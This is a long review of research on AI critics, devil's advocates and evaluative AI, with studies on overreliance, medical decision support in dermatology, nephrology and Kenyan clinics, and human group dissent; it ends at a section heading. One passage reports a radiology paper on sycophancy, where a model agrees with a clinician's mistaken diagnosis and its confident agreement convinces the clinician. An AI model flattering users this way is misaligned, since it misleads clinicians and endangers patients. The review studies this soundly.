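A user who asks an AI for criticism has to choose what it should criticise. For example, a loan officer might be inclined to refuse an application that the bank's scoring system recommends approving. She could ask a chatbot to argue against her refusal or against the system's recommendation. She could also show it a lending policy she has drafted and ask what is wrong with it.

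Suppose a loan officer has refused a loan that an AI system recommended approving. Arguments against her refusal counter her attachment to her first judgement, but they may lead her to approve a loan she was right to refuse. Arguments against the system's recommendation counter automation bias, but since she already disagrees with the recommendation, they mostly give her more reasons for what she already believed. They could have been very useful if she had been about to accept the recommendation without reading the file. If she asks for criticism of a draft policy, it may reveal something she overlooked, or it may only make her feel that she has tested the policy.

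### A critic that always objects

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a devil's advocate with two other kinds of AI help. The 140 participants each sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people in pilot studies got right about 80% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's contribution and then answered again.

For some participants, the AI acted as a recommender, naming the likeliest category and highlighting words that counted for and against it. For others, it acted as an analyser, highlighting words for and against every category and marking two as plausible without choosing between them. For a third group, it acted as a devil's advocate, highlighting only words that counted against the participant's answer and pointing to an alternative, even when its own prediction agreed with the participant's. In each role,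 the AI was right on 90% of the items for some participants and 65% for others, and the researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender beat analyser (p < 0.001) and devil's advocate (p < 0.05) | Analyser beat devil's advocate (p < 0.001) but not clearly the recommender |
| Overreliance | Lower with devil's advocate than analyser (p < 0.01) | Lower with analyser (p < 0.001) and devil's advocate (p < 0.05) than recommender |
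| Underreliance | Lower with recommender than analyser (p < 0.01) and devil's advocate (p < 0.001) | Higher with devil's advocate |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate consistently reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. The evidence on overreliance is thin for the better AI, which was wrong on only two of the 20 items. With about 23 people in each group, there were fewer than 50 judgements on those items per role. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, regardless of the AI's accuracy.

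The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because its AIs were small text classifiers whose "criticism" was a set of highlighted words that nobody had asked for. But it clearly shows what a critic has to achieve to be worth having.

#### Trading one kind of mistake for another

Ma and colleagues define overreliance as the share of wrong final answers on items the AI got wrong, and underreliance as the share of wrong final answers on items it got right. (People with the devil's advocate never saw the AI's prediction, so "reliance" is a loose word for this.) Call these shares O and U, and let a be the AI's accuracy. The share of all answers that people get wrong is then

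(1 − a)O + aU

Suppose a critic lowers O by x points and raises U by y points. Accuracy improves only if (1 − a)x is larger than ay, or

x/y > a/(1 − a)

| AI's accuracy | Points of overreliance the critic must remove for each point of underreliance it adds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 65% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

This is the first section's condition for switching answers, with the AI's odds of being right in place of the user's. A critic that makes people more doubtful of all advice, right or wrong, will seem to help when the AI is often wrong and to hurt when it is usually right, even if it affects people the same way in both cases. Such a critic becomes harder to justify as models become more accurate.

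The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, though some often do more harm than others. Ma and colleagues suggest using a devil's advocate where overreliance is especially dangerous, even if the AI is accurate. If wrongly following the AI does nine times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it, the last row's threshold falls from 9 to 1.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a less combative critic. He describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never recommends a decision.

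Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that people often pay little attention to its explanation. Experts tend to think of a few likely options and then look for evidence on each, so he thinks software should supply that evidence. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore the options.

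When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence about what people would use. Miller also cites an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which the methods that best reduced overreliance, such as making people decide before they saw the AI's advice, were the ones participants liked least.

#### A test that worked

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age, location and construction quality. One group also saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, with no prediction.

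The evidence came as "weights". For a feature x and a hypothesis h, the weight of evidence is

log [P(x given h) / P(x given not h)]

If 40% of high-priced houses are new and only 10% of the others are, high-priced houses are four times as likely to be new. The weight is log 4, which is positive, so being new is evidence for a high price. It multiplies the odds of a high price by four, as the gearbox recall did to the odds that a car was unreliable. A ratio below one gives a negative weight, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

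| | Prediction and its evidence | That evidence only | Evidence on every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The group with evidence on every band had a significantly better Brier score than either of the others, and took no longer. But its score was still worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. Because no group worked unaided, the experiment can't show whether any of this help was better than none.

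The questions were also unusual. Le and colleagues chose six houses that the model got right and six that it got wrong, so anything that made people less willing to follow it had a good chance of helping. Evidence on every band cut overreliance by 20.6 points and added 6.6 points of underreliance, a ratio of 3.1. By the formula above, that trade pays off only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. (The true limit is probably lower. Le and colleagues count overreliance only when people choose the model's wrong answer, and someone who avoids that can still choose the other wrong one.)

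In a follow-up, another 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on every band referred to it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two bands had equally good support. But they went wrong when the evidence itself was misleading. For one house, all the evidence on "medium" was favourable and there was strong evidence against "high", so everyone chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Hiding a model's recommendation doesn't remove its errors, because the same model produces the evidence.

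#### A test that didn't

In October 2024, Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 characteristics of each person, such as age, education and number of children. The groups differed in the help they got from a simple statistical model:

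| Help available | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, on screen from the start | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, at the click of a button | 0.230 |

Kornowicz's version of evaluative AI, in the bottom row, came last, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). Each person made four estimates, which gives a noisy score, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

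This is one of the few experiments in which people had to ask for the evidence against a view. Separate buttons revealed the evidence for and against a high income, and 57 of the 91 people in that group used both in every round, usually within a few seconds. The rest skipped at least some of the evidence, although accurate estimates could earn them up to £6 on top of a £3 fee. People with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer of the individual's characteristics when they described how they had decided. Those with the buttons mentioned 1.59 on average, compared with 3.08 for those working alone. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI help may have left some of the thinking to the AI.

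Kornowicz points to several differences that might explain the conflicting results. Judging which of three price bands a house falls into is more subjective than judging whether an income is above or below the median. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence by default, while Kornowicz let people ignore it. He also added written explanations because people in a pretest had struggled with bar charts like those Le and colleagues used.

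The models' accuracy may matter more than any of these. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the sample (75%). If Le and colleagues' rates of overreliance and underreliance had held with a model that accurate, replacing the recommendation with evidence would have raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The two experiments used different measures, so model accuracy can't fully explain their different results, but the results conflict less than they appear to.

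### Commentary that defends the AI's advice

A language model can also analyze another AI's recommendation. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, had GPT-4 write short analyses of a simpler model's recommendations. In one task, 134 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with recommendations that were right 76% of the time. In another, 150 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, with recommendations that were right 62% of the time. Some participants saw GPT-4's analyses all at once, some saw them one by one, and some saw only the recommendations.

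The comments did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance in either task. This is weak evidence about critics, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to explain how each fact supported the recommendation. Its comments defended both good and bad advice, so they did not help people tell them apart.

Li and colleagues then made the comments useful by choosing which ones to show. They trained a model on the earlier participants' behaviour to predict how each comment would change a person's decision. For each case, they also combined the AI's advice with an estimate of what a person would decide unaided, a combination that tends to be more accurate than either alone. The system showed whichever comment was most likely to move the person towards this combined answer, and stopped when no remaining comment would help. In a new experiment, people who saw the selected comments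 were significantly more accurate and less overreliant than people who saw comments chosen in other ways.

Since every comment supported the AI's advice, the system presumably steered people away from bad advice by showing them the least convincing arguments for it. This raised accuracy, but people's own reasoning may not have improved at all, because the system was guiding them towards an answer it had already selected.

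### Criticising drafts and plans

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" that criticises work instead of producing it. The criticism might address a report's weak arguments, its assumptions, or whether it is worth writing. He warns that constant criticism would frustrate people, and does not settle how much criticism software should offer, or when.

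In *It makes you think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues tested AI criticism with 24 people who used a spreadsheet to shortlist either charities for grants or films for a family evening. An AI suggested factors to rank them by, such as how specific a charity's proposal was. For half the participants, each suggestion came with a "provocation", a criticism of no more than two sentences. One pointed out that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success. The provocations criticized the AI's own suggestions, and participants hadn't asked for them.

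The evidence that provocations encourage critical thinking comes from interviews and from what participants said aloud as they worked. None of the numerical comparisons was statistically significant, including those of questionnaire answers on reflection and trust and of how often people reflected aloud. Shortlists varied more between participants who saw provocations. The median similarity between two people's lists (where 1 means identical) was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without for charities, and 0.55 with and 0.77 without for films. But only six people did each task in each condition, and these differences weren't significant either.

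More variety wouldn't necessarily mean better shortlists, since shortlists can also vary because some people chose badly. Drosos and colleagues couldn't test whether the shortlists were better because they had told participants that there was no correct solution. They also acknowledge that they risked favouring provocations because they are invested in critical thinking. They say they looked for other interpretations and then discarded many of their initial themes.

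#### An agent that speaks for the people affected

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) built a harsher critic. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, a third of the students simply reviewed their work. Another third followed a written guide to thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received two rounds of objections from an agent running on GPT-4.1, each in the voice of someone with a stake in the website. All the students then revised their drafts.

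| Average per student | Reviewed alone | Written guide | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

Students with the guide or the agent edited significantly more ideas than those who reviewed their work alone, and reported more reconsideration. The agent and the guide didn't differ significantly on any of these measures, which suggests much of the benefit may come from having a method, whether or not an AI applies it. One advantage of the agent was that its objections were specific. When one student planned to merge duplicate reports automatically, the agent objected that residents might feel the city had devalued their effort, and the student changed the design to add each person's name to the existing report. Students with the guide added the fewest ideas,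 and one said that wondering whether the people affected would approve had "brought all those ideas down".

Major redesigns were rare in every group, perhaps partly because of how students used a feature that let them mark areas where they wanted no more objections. Eleven of the 15 students with the agent moved existing ideas into these areas, and some did so to protect their plan to use a chatbot or other AI. They may have been right to protect it, but a person who controls the critic can steer it away from the assumptions that most need testing.

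Nobody outside the experiment rated the designs, so Han and Martelaro can't say whether the edits improved them. Several students felt more confident because they had tested their ideas against the agent. The researchers consider this a risk, since students can't learn from invented objections how common or serious a concern is among real residents.

### Doctors who decide before seeing the AI's answer

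More recent trials in medicine score professionals' answers before and after they see an AI's output. In most of them, the AI gives its own answer and isn't told to object, so it criticises the doctor's judgement only by giving a different answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions and then saw the answer and sources of an AI called CORA. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians abandoned 23 of their 521 initially right answers (4.4%) and corrected 110 of their 215 initially wrong ones (51%). They were therefore almost 12 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, and any ratio above about 2.4 would have raised accuracy.

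The COVID-19 judges who faced a single AI opponent had a ratio of only 1.47. Physicians know far more about skin disease than those judges knew about masks and vaccines. CORA was also meant to give the correct answer, while the judges' opponent argued for whichever answer it was assigned. Both differences probably matter, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

CORA's trial had no control group, and a trial in kidney medicine shows why that matters. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, randomly assigned 97 doctors to diagnose difficult written cases alone or to diagnose them and then see GPT-5's suggestions. A case counted as solved if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the GPT-5 group solved 25.4% of cases before seeing the suggestions and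 57.5% after, a gain of 32 points. But doctors working alone solved 37.2%, so the benefit of GPT-5 was about 20 points. Doctors who knew that suggestions were coming may have put less effort into their first answers.

When GPT-5 was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor corrected the mistake in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Only one of 69 right answers (1.5%) became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Those 69 appear to be all of the doctors' initially right answers, including any that GPT-5 agreed with, so wrong suggestions could mislead doctors more than 1.5% of the time. Even so, ignoring good advice led to far more wrong answers than following bad advice. GPT-5 alone solved 77.1% of the cases.

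Doctors in other studies also held on to their first thoughts. In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), a study of Google's diagnostic system AMIE, clinicians tended to anchor on the diagnoses they had made before seeing the system's list. A trainee quoted in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study from 2026, described the attitude this way: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That is sensible when the doctor is better than the AI, as in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), where the residents' first choice was correct 90% of the time, compared with 83% for AMIE. After reading AMIE's response, the residents were right 89% of the time, so their caution did no harm in that study.

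Bentegeac and colleagues describe a less encouraging 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and others. Doctors with access to a language model did no better than doctors with their usual resources (a difference of 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8), although the model alone beat both groups by 16 points. Stronger models may explain some of the change since then. Differences in procedure may also contribute, because Bentegeac's doctors received a fixed set of suggestions and were compared with doctors who had no other resources to consult.

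In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for clinicians and an AI to work together on diagnoses and found a benefit. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary, clinicians scored 85% with one and 82% with the other, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

#### Whether the AI should see the doctor's answer

An AI critic needs to see a person's judgement to criticise it, but seeing it may make the model more likely to agree. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which the model agrees with a clinician's mistaken diagnosis and its confident agreement then convinces the clinician. The paper's proposed safeguards include recording the doctor's and the model's judgements separately before either sees the other's, and explicitly asking the model to challenge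 the assumptions in the prompt. These safeguards are still untested, but asking for the challenge after both judgements are recorded would at least stop the model from simply copying the doctor.

### A critic that usually stays silent

The largest trial of an AI that criticises professionals' work took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit. OpenAI, which helped study the tool, describes it as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error.

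A selective AI critic differs from a devil's advocate because its objections are evidence of a mistake. Suppose a clinician makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 visits. A devil's advocate objects in all 100, so an objection leaves the chance of a mistake at 10%. If a selective critic objects to eight of the 10 mistakes and nine of the 90 sound decisions, eight of its 17 objections are justified, so an objection raises the chance of a mistake to 47%. The clinician should therefore take the objection seriously even before reading the argument.

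Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits an AI tool that ran on GPT-4o with helping her recognise a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an early study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with an AI decision-support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Doctors judged this by reading the records, and they often disagreed about whether an error was present. Their agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benefits were larger when AI models graded the records. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% based on GPT-4.1's grades, compared with 12.7% based on the doctors'.

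In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. Between April and July 2025 they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher). Treatment failed so rarely that even a useful tool could have prevented few failures.

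Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The notes in that group were also more complete, which may have made equally good decisions look better to the reviewers.

Patients may also have gained so little because clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified only 28.4% of the time. Some clinicians may have had good reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. But underreliance seems to have been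 a much bigger problem than overreliance, as it was among the kidney doctors.

With a selective critic, unlike a devil's advocate, people may take the lack of an objection as approval. In the example above, the tool misses two mistakes in the 83 visits where it raises no objection, and a clinician who has come to depend on it may stop looking for them. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians with the tool identified 50% of eligible patients as being at risk of diabetes, while clinicians without it identified 54%, a small but statistically significant difference. That could reflect such dependence, but it was one of many secondary comparisons, so it may be chance, and the trial didn't test whether clinicians had become less watchful.

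## Devil's advocates in groups, human and artificial

The Kenyan clinicians each worked alone with a patient, but juries, hiring committees and company boards decide together. Members with doubts may keep quiet when everyone else seems to agree, a risk that a person deciding alone doesn't face. To prevent this, organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's favoured option, whatever the advocate thinks of it. A user who types "argue against me" gives a chatbot the same job, so experiments with human advocates are useful evidence about how people respond to counterarguments made on request.

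### Criticising a plan or proposing another

A devil's advocate only has to criticise a plan. In a related method called dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a different plan. Cosier, a management researcher who compared the two methods, regards this as the fundamental difference between them. If a bakery wants to open a second shop, a devil's advocate might object that the rent is too high. In dialectical inquiry, the critics would also have to work out an alternative, such as selling bread to supermarkets, and the group would then debate both plans.

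Both methods seem to work better than seeking consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, cite earlier research in which groups using either method made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. They argue that the two methods make better use of each member's abilities. Groups using them produced significantly better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than their members did on average.

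Charles Schwenk reviewed this research more than once. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), his 1990 summary found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that both methods had improved on expert advice that nobody challenged.

Researchers have not agreed on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled past experiments to settle the dispute, but individual experiments continued to conflict. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups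 and found that devil's advocacy brought out better assumptions, though the groups using it took longer to make their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers ran a simulated business, and dialectical inquiry led to the best long-term planning. Participants also liked it best, unlike those in earlier experiments.

Most of this research depends on ratings of quality, because a business plan has no single right answer. The results are less favorable for sales forecasts, which can be checked against actual sales. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes a 1989 experiment by Janet Sniezek in which small groups of undergraduates predicted a campus shop's sales for the next month. Some groups had to think of every reason why sales might be higher or lower than the average of their individual forecasts. They reduced their error by 1.3% relative to that average,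 compared with 0.8% for groups that just talked until they agreed. Groups that chose one member to decide reduced their error the most, by 7.5%.

Even those groups would have done better with less discussion. After talking to the others, the chosen members shifted their forecasts towards the group's average, and their errors grew by 8.5%. Sniezek's experiment was small and covered only one kind of forecast, but it suggests that discussing reasons on both sides can do very little for accuracy, and that discussion can draw a group's best judge away from a good answer.

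### Role-play and real disagreement

People may take an objection less seriously when they know that the person making it is playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in an experiment that Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but that the researchers had prepared in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others believed that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

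*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment measured how many solutions people came up with and how good they were. It compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The authentic dissenter produced better results than all three.

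The advocate who believed the assigned position and argued for it still had less effect than someone who had spoken up without an assignment, so sincerity alone was evidently not enough. If the assignment itself weakens dissent, a requested counterargument starts at a disadvantage, whether a person or an AI writes it.

Nemeth offers an explanation in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says that someone who truly holds a different view stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with a person who is only pretending.

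People may also be reasoning well when they give a colleague's sincere objection more weight than a devil's advocate's, even if both make the same points. The sincere objection is itself some evidence that the plan is bad, whereas an appointed critic, like a chatbot told to disagree, would have objected to any plan. This difference doesn't explain why a devil's advocate would prompt people to defend themselves.

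Real disagreement also affects which evidence a group looks for. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues studied this with 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They formed groups of three in which either all members favoured the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent confirmation bias in the groups' search for information, and confidence was an important part of the explanation.

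A less one-sided search doesn't guarantee a better decision, but other research links real disagreement to decision quality more directly. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. The task was a hidden profile, in which each member knows only some of the facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Groups whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions than groups whose members all started out favouring the same inferior candidate.

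A manager can appoint a devil's advocate but can't order somebody to disagree sincerely. The manager can often find out whether someone already does. One way is the Delphi method, in which people state their opinions and reasons anonymously, read everyone else's, and repeat this over several rounds. Collins reports that Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of individual judgements in 12 of 14 studies.

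### What an AI shares with a human advocate

Few people think an AI advocate believes what it writes, and a human playing devil's advocate has the same main weakness. This may be why people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought their opponent was an AI. Nemeth's account would also predict less arguing back, but she regards arguing with a dissenter as the source of better thinking. An AI could therefore be good at changing people's opinions but poor at getting them to think of new possibilities.

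The AI avoids two other problems. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people who play devil's advocate may worry whether the group will still accept them. A chatbot has no standing in the group to lose. The paper also notes that people may argue poorly for a position they don't believe, whereas recent models can argue fluently for wrong answers.

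Better arguments may not be enough, however. Nemeth's participants read the same arguments from the authentic dissenter and the devil's advocate, so weaker arguments can't explain the advocate's disadvantage in that experiment. An AI advocate may also be easier to ignore than a human colleague, because ignoring a chatbot isn't rude.

### Four AI advocates in one experiment

Chiang and colleagues put an AI devil's advocate in 96 groups and left another 24 without one. The 350 participants, mostly in groups of three, predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw one from an AI called RiskComp. The group discussed the case in a chat, everyone predicted again, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

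The devil's advocate was a separate and now very old model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The participants hadn't asked for it, but they knew it would join the discussion. In some groups it opposed RiskComp's prediction, and in others it opposed the view that most members had started with. It also intervened in one of two ways. The non-interactive version posted three criticisms of fewer than 20 words each at the start and nothing afterward. The interactive version read each message as it arrived and questioned any reason someone gave for the position it was supposed to oppose.

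| Devil's advocate | Groups | Accuracy, compared with no advocate | Following RiskComp when it was right | Following RiskComp when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes RiskComp, interactive | 28 | Higher (p = 0.047) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Opposes RiskComp, non-interactive | 28 | No clear change | Possibly more often (p = 0.062) | No clear change |
| Opposes the majority, interactive | 17 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
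| Opposes the majority, non-interactive | 23 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The only significant gain was 0.135 standard deviations. For answers that are either right or wrong, that is at most about seven percentage points, or about half of one case among the eight each group judged. The table contains twelve comparisons, so one p-value just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

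RiskComp was an easy AI to criticize. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately removed Black defendants with few previous offences from its training data. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others, or 56% overall. By the formula in the previous section, a critic of an AI that weak only has to remove about 1.3 points of overreliance for each point of underreliance it adds to break even. Participants also had reason to trust RiskComp too much, because it had been right in six of the eight practice cases they saw.

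The interactive critic helped mainly with defendants whom RiskComp had been trained to assess. It did not reliably help with defendants missing from RiskComp's training data, where groups most needed to distrust RiskComp. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave the critic only RiskComp's predictions and no information about how RiskComp was trained. Users who want a chatbot to criticise another system's advice may therefore get better criticism if they tell it what they know about that system.

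The non-interactive critic of RiskComp may have had the opposite of its intended effect, since groups seemed to follow RiskComp more often when it was right. The result was not quite significant, so it may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it may be because three short objections are easy to answer, and people who have just answered them may feel more confident in what they were defending. This would resemble what Nemeth found with human advocates, and it would be reasonable up to a point, because a weak case against a belief should make people more confident in it.

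#### Why opposing the majority did little

Chiang and colleagues had not expected the advocates that opposed the majority to have so little effect. They suggest that GPT-3.5 wasn't creative enough to make a convincing case for an unpopular view. They also suspect that having their judgement criticised made members less confident and less willing to talk. Groups had shorter discussions when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp, presumably because members were more comfortable joining in the criticism of RiskComp than having the advocate criticise them.

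These advocates were also tested in only 40 groups in total, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A stronger model might also do better. But of the four designs, opposing the majority is the closest to asking a chatbot to argue against a team's plan, and this experiment provides no evidence that it works.

#### More accurate but less satisfied

People whose groups had the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate but rated their own success lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups with the non-interactive critic. They also rated their teammates' information less useful, at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument made people uncomfortable. It may also have made them more realistic, since the cases were hard and a rating above 4 was generous. The researchers didn't ask people how likely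 each answer was to be right, so the experiment can't distinguish discomfort from better calibration.

Participants rated the interactive advocates higher in quality than the non-interactive ones, but they lost patience when an advocate repeated itself, and one person suggested that the group leave it to argue alone.

### Juniors, seniors and an AI dissenter

A junior employee may see a problem with a plan but say nothing because its supporters decide on bonuses. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested whether an AI could make it easier to disagree. They put 48 Koreans into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe choice and juniors a bold one, and the seniors could award the junior a bonus.

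Each group made one decision without AI and another in which GPT-4o questioned the majority's view about every eight messages, without being asked. Juniors' satisfaction with how the group decided rose from 3.92 to 4.68 on a 7-point scale, and their satisfaction with the decision itself rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors became more satisfied too. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without suffering for it, did not change significantly for juniors or seniors. One junior described feeling relieved at no longer being the only person with a different opinion.

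#### When the AI speaks for the junior

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the experiment to 96 people in 24 groups. In half the groups, the junior could also message the AI privately, and the AI rephrased those messages and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this, and the AI also kept posting its own counterarguments so that they couldn't tell which messages came from the junior.

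| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with how the group decided | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The disguise made juniors feel much less safe, though Lee and colleagues had expected it to make them feel safer. Seniors often ignored the AI's messages. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't hurt anyone when the messages contained only the AI's own points, but when one contained a junior's idea, the junior saw the group ignore it and couldn't say whose idea it was. Juniors also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI, and wait for its next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on.

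The two papers probably share data. Juniors' safety ratings with AI counterarguments have the same average and spread in both, and some quotations are nearly identical. The 2026 results for AI counterarguments therefore shouldn't count as a replication. If the 12 groups are the same, their juniors averaged 3.67 without AI, so their sense of safety rose slightly with AI counterarguments, even though the table makes it look as if it fell slightly. The juniors with relayed messages must then have averaged about 4.8 without AI and fallen by about 1.7 points. All of these averages are uncertain because each condition had only 12 juniors.

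Anonymity does not always backfire. In the Delphi method everyone is anonymous, so a group cannot ignore anonymous opinions without ignoring all of them. In Lee's experiment only the junior's opinions were anonymous, and they came from a source that the seniors felt free to dismiss.

#### Feeling heard and deciding well

Neither of Lee's papers measures whether the groups made better decisions. The tasks had no correct answer, and the seniors' cautious choice may have been wise. In the larger experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. One junior said that if the outcome will be the same, the group might as well decide without the AI.

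Satisfaction still matters, because people who feel respected may speak up sooner next time. But an AI that makes juniors happier with a decision they barely influenced could make a one-sided process look fair. Chiang's most accurate groups were less pleased with their work, and Lee's juniors were more pleased with decisions that mostly went against them, so a company that chose an AI advocate by staff preference could easily pick the wrong one.

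### Facilitators that take no side

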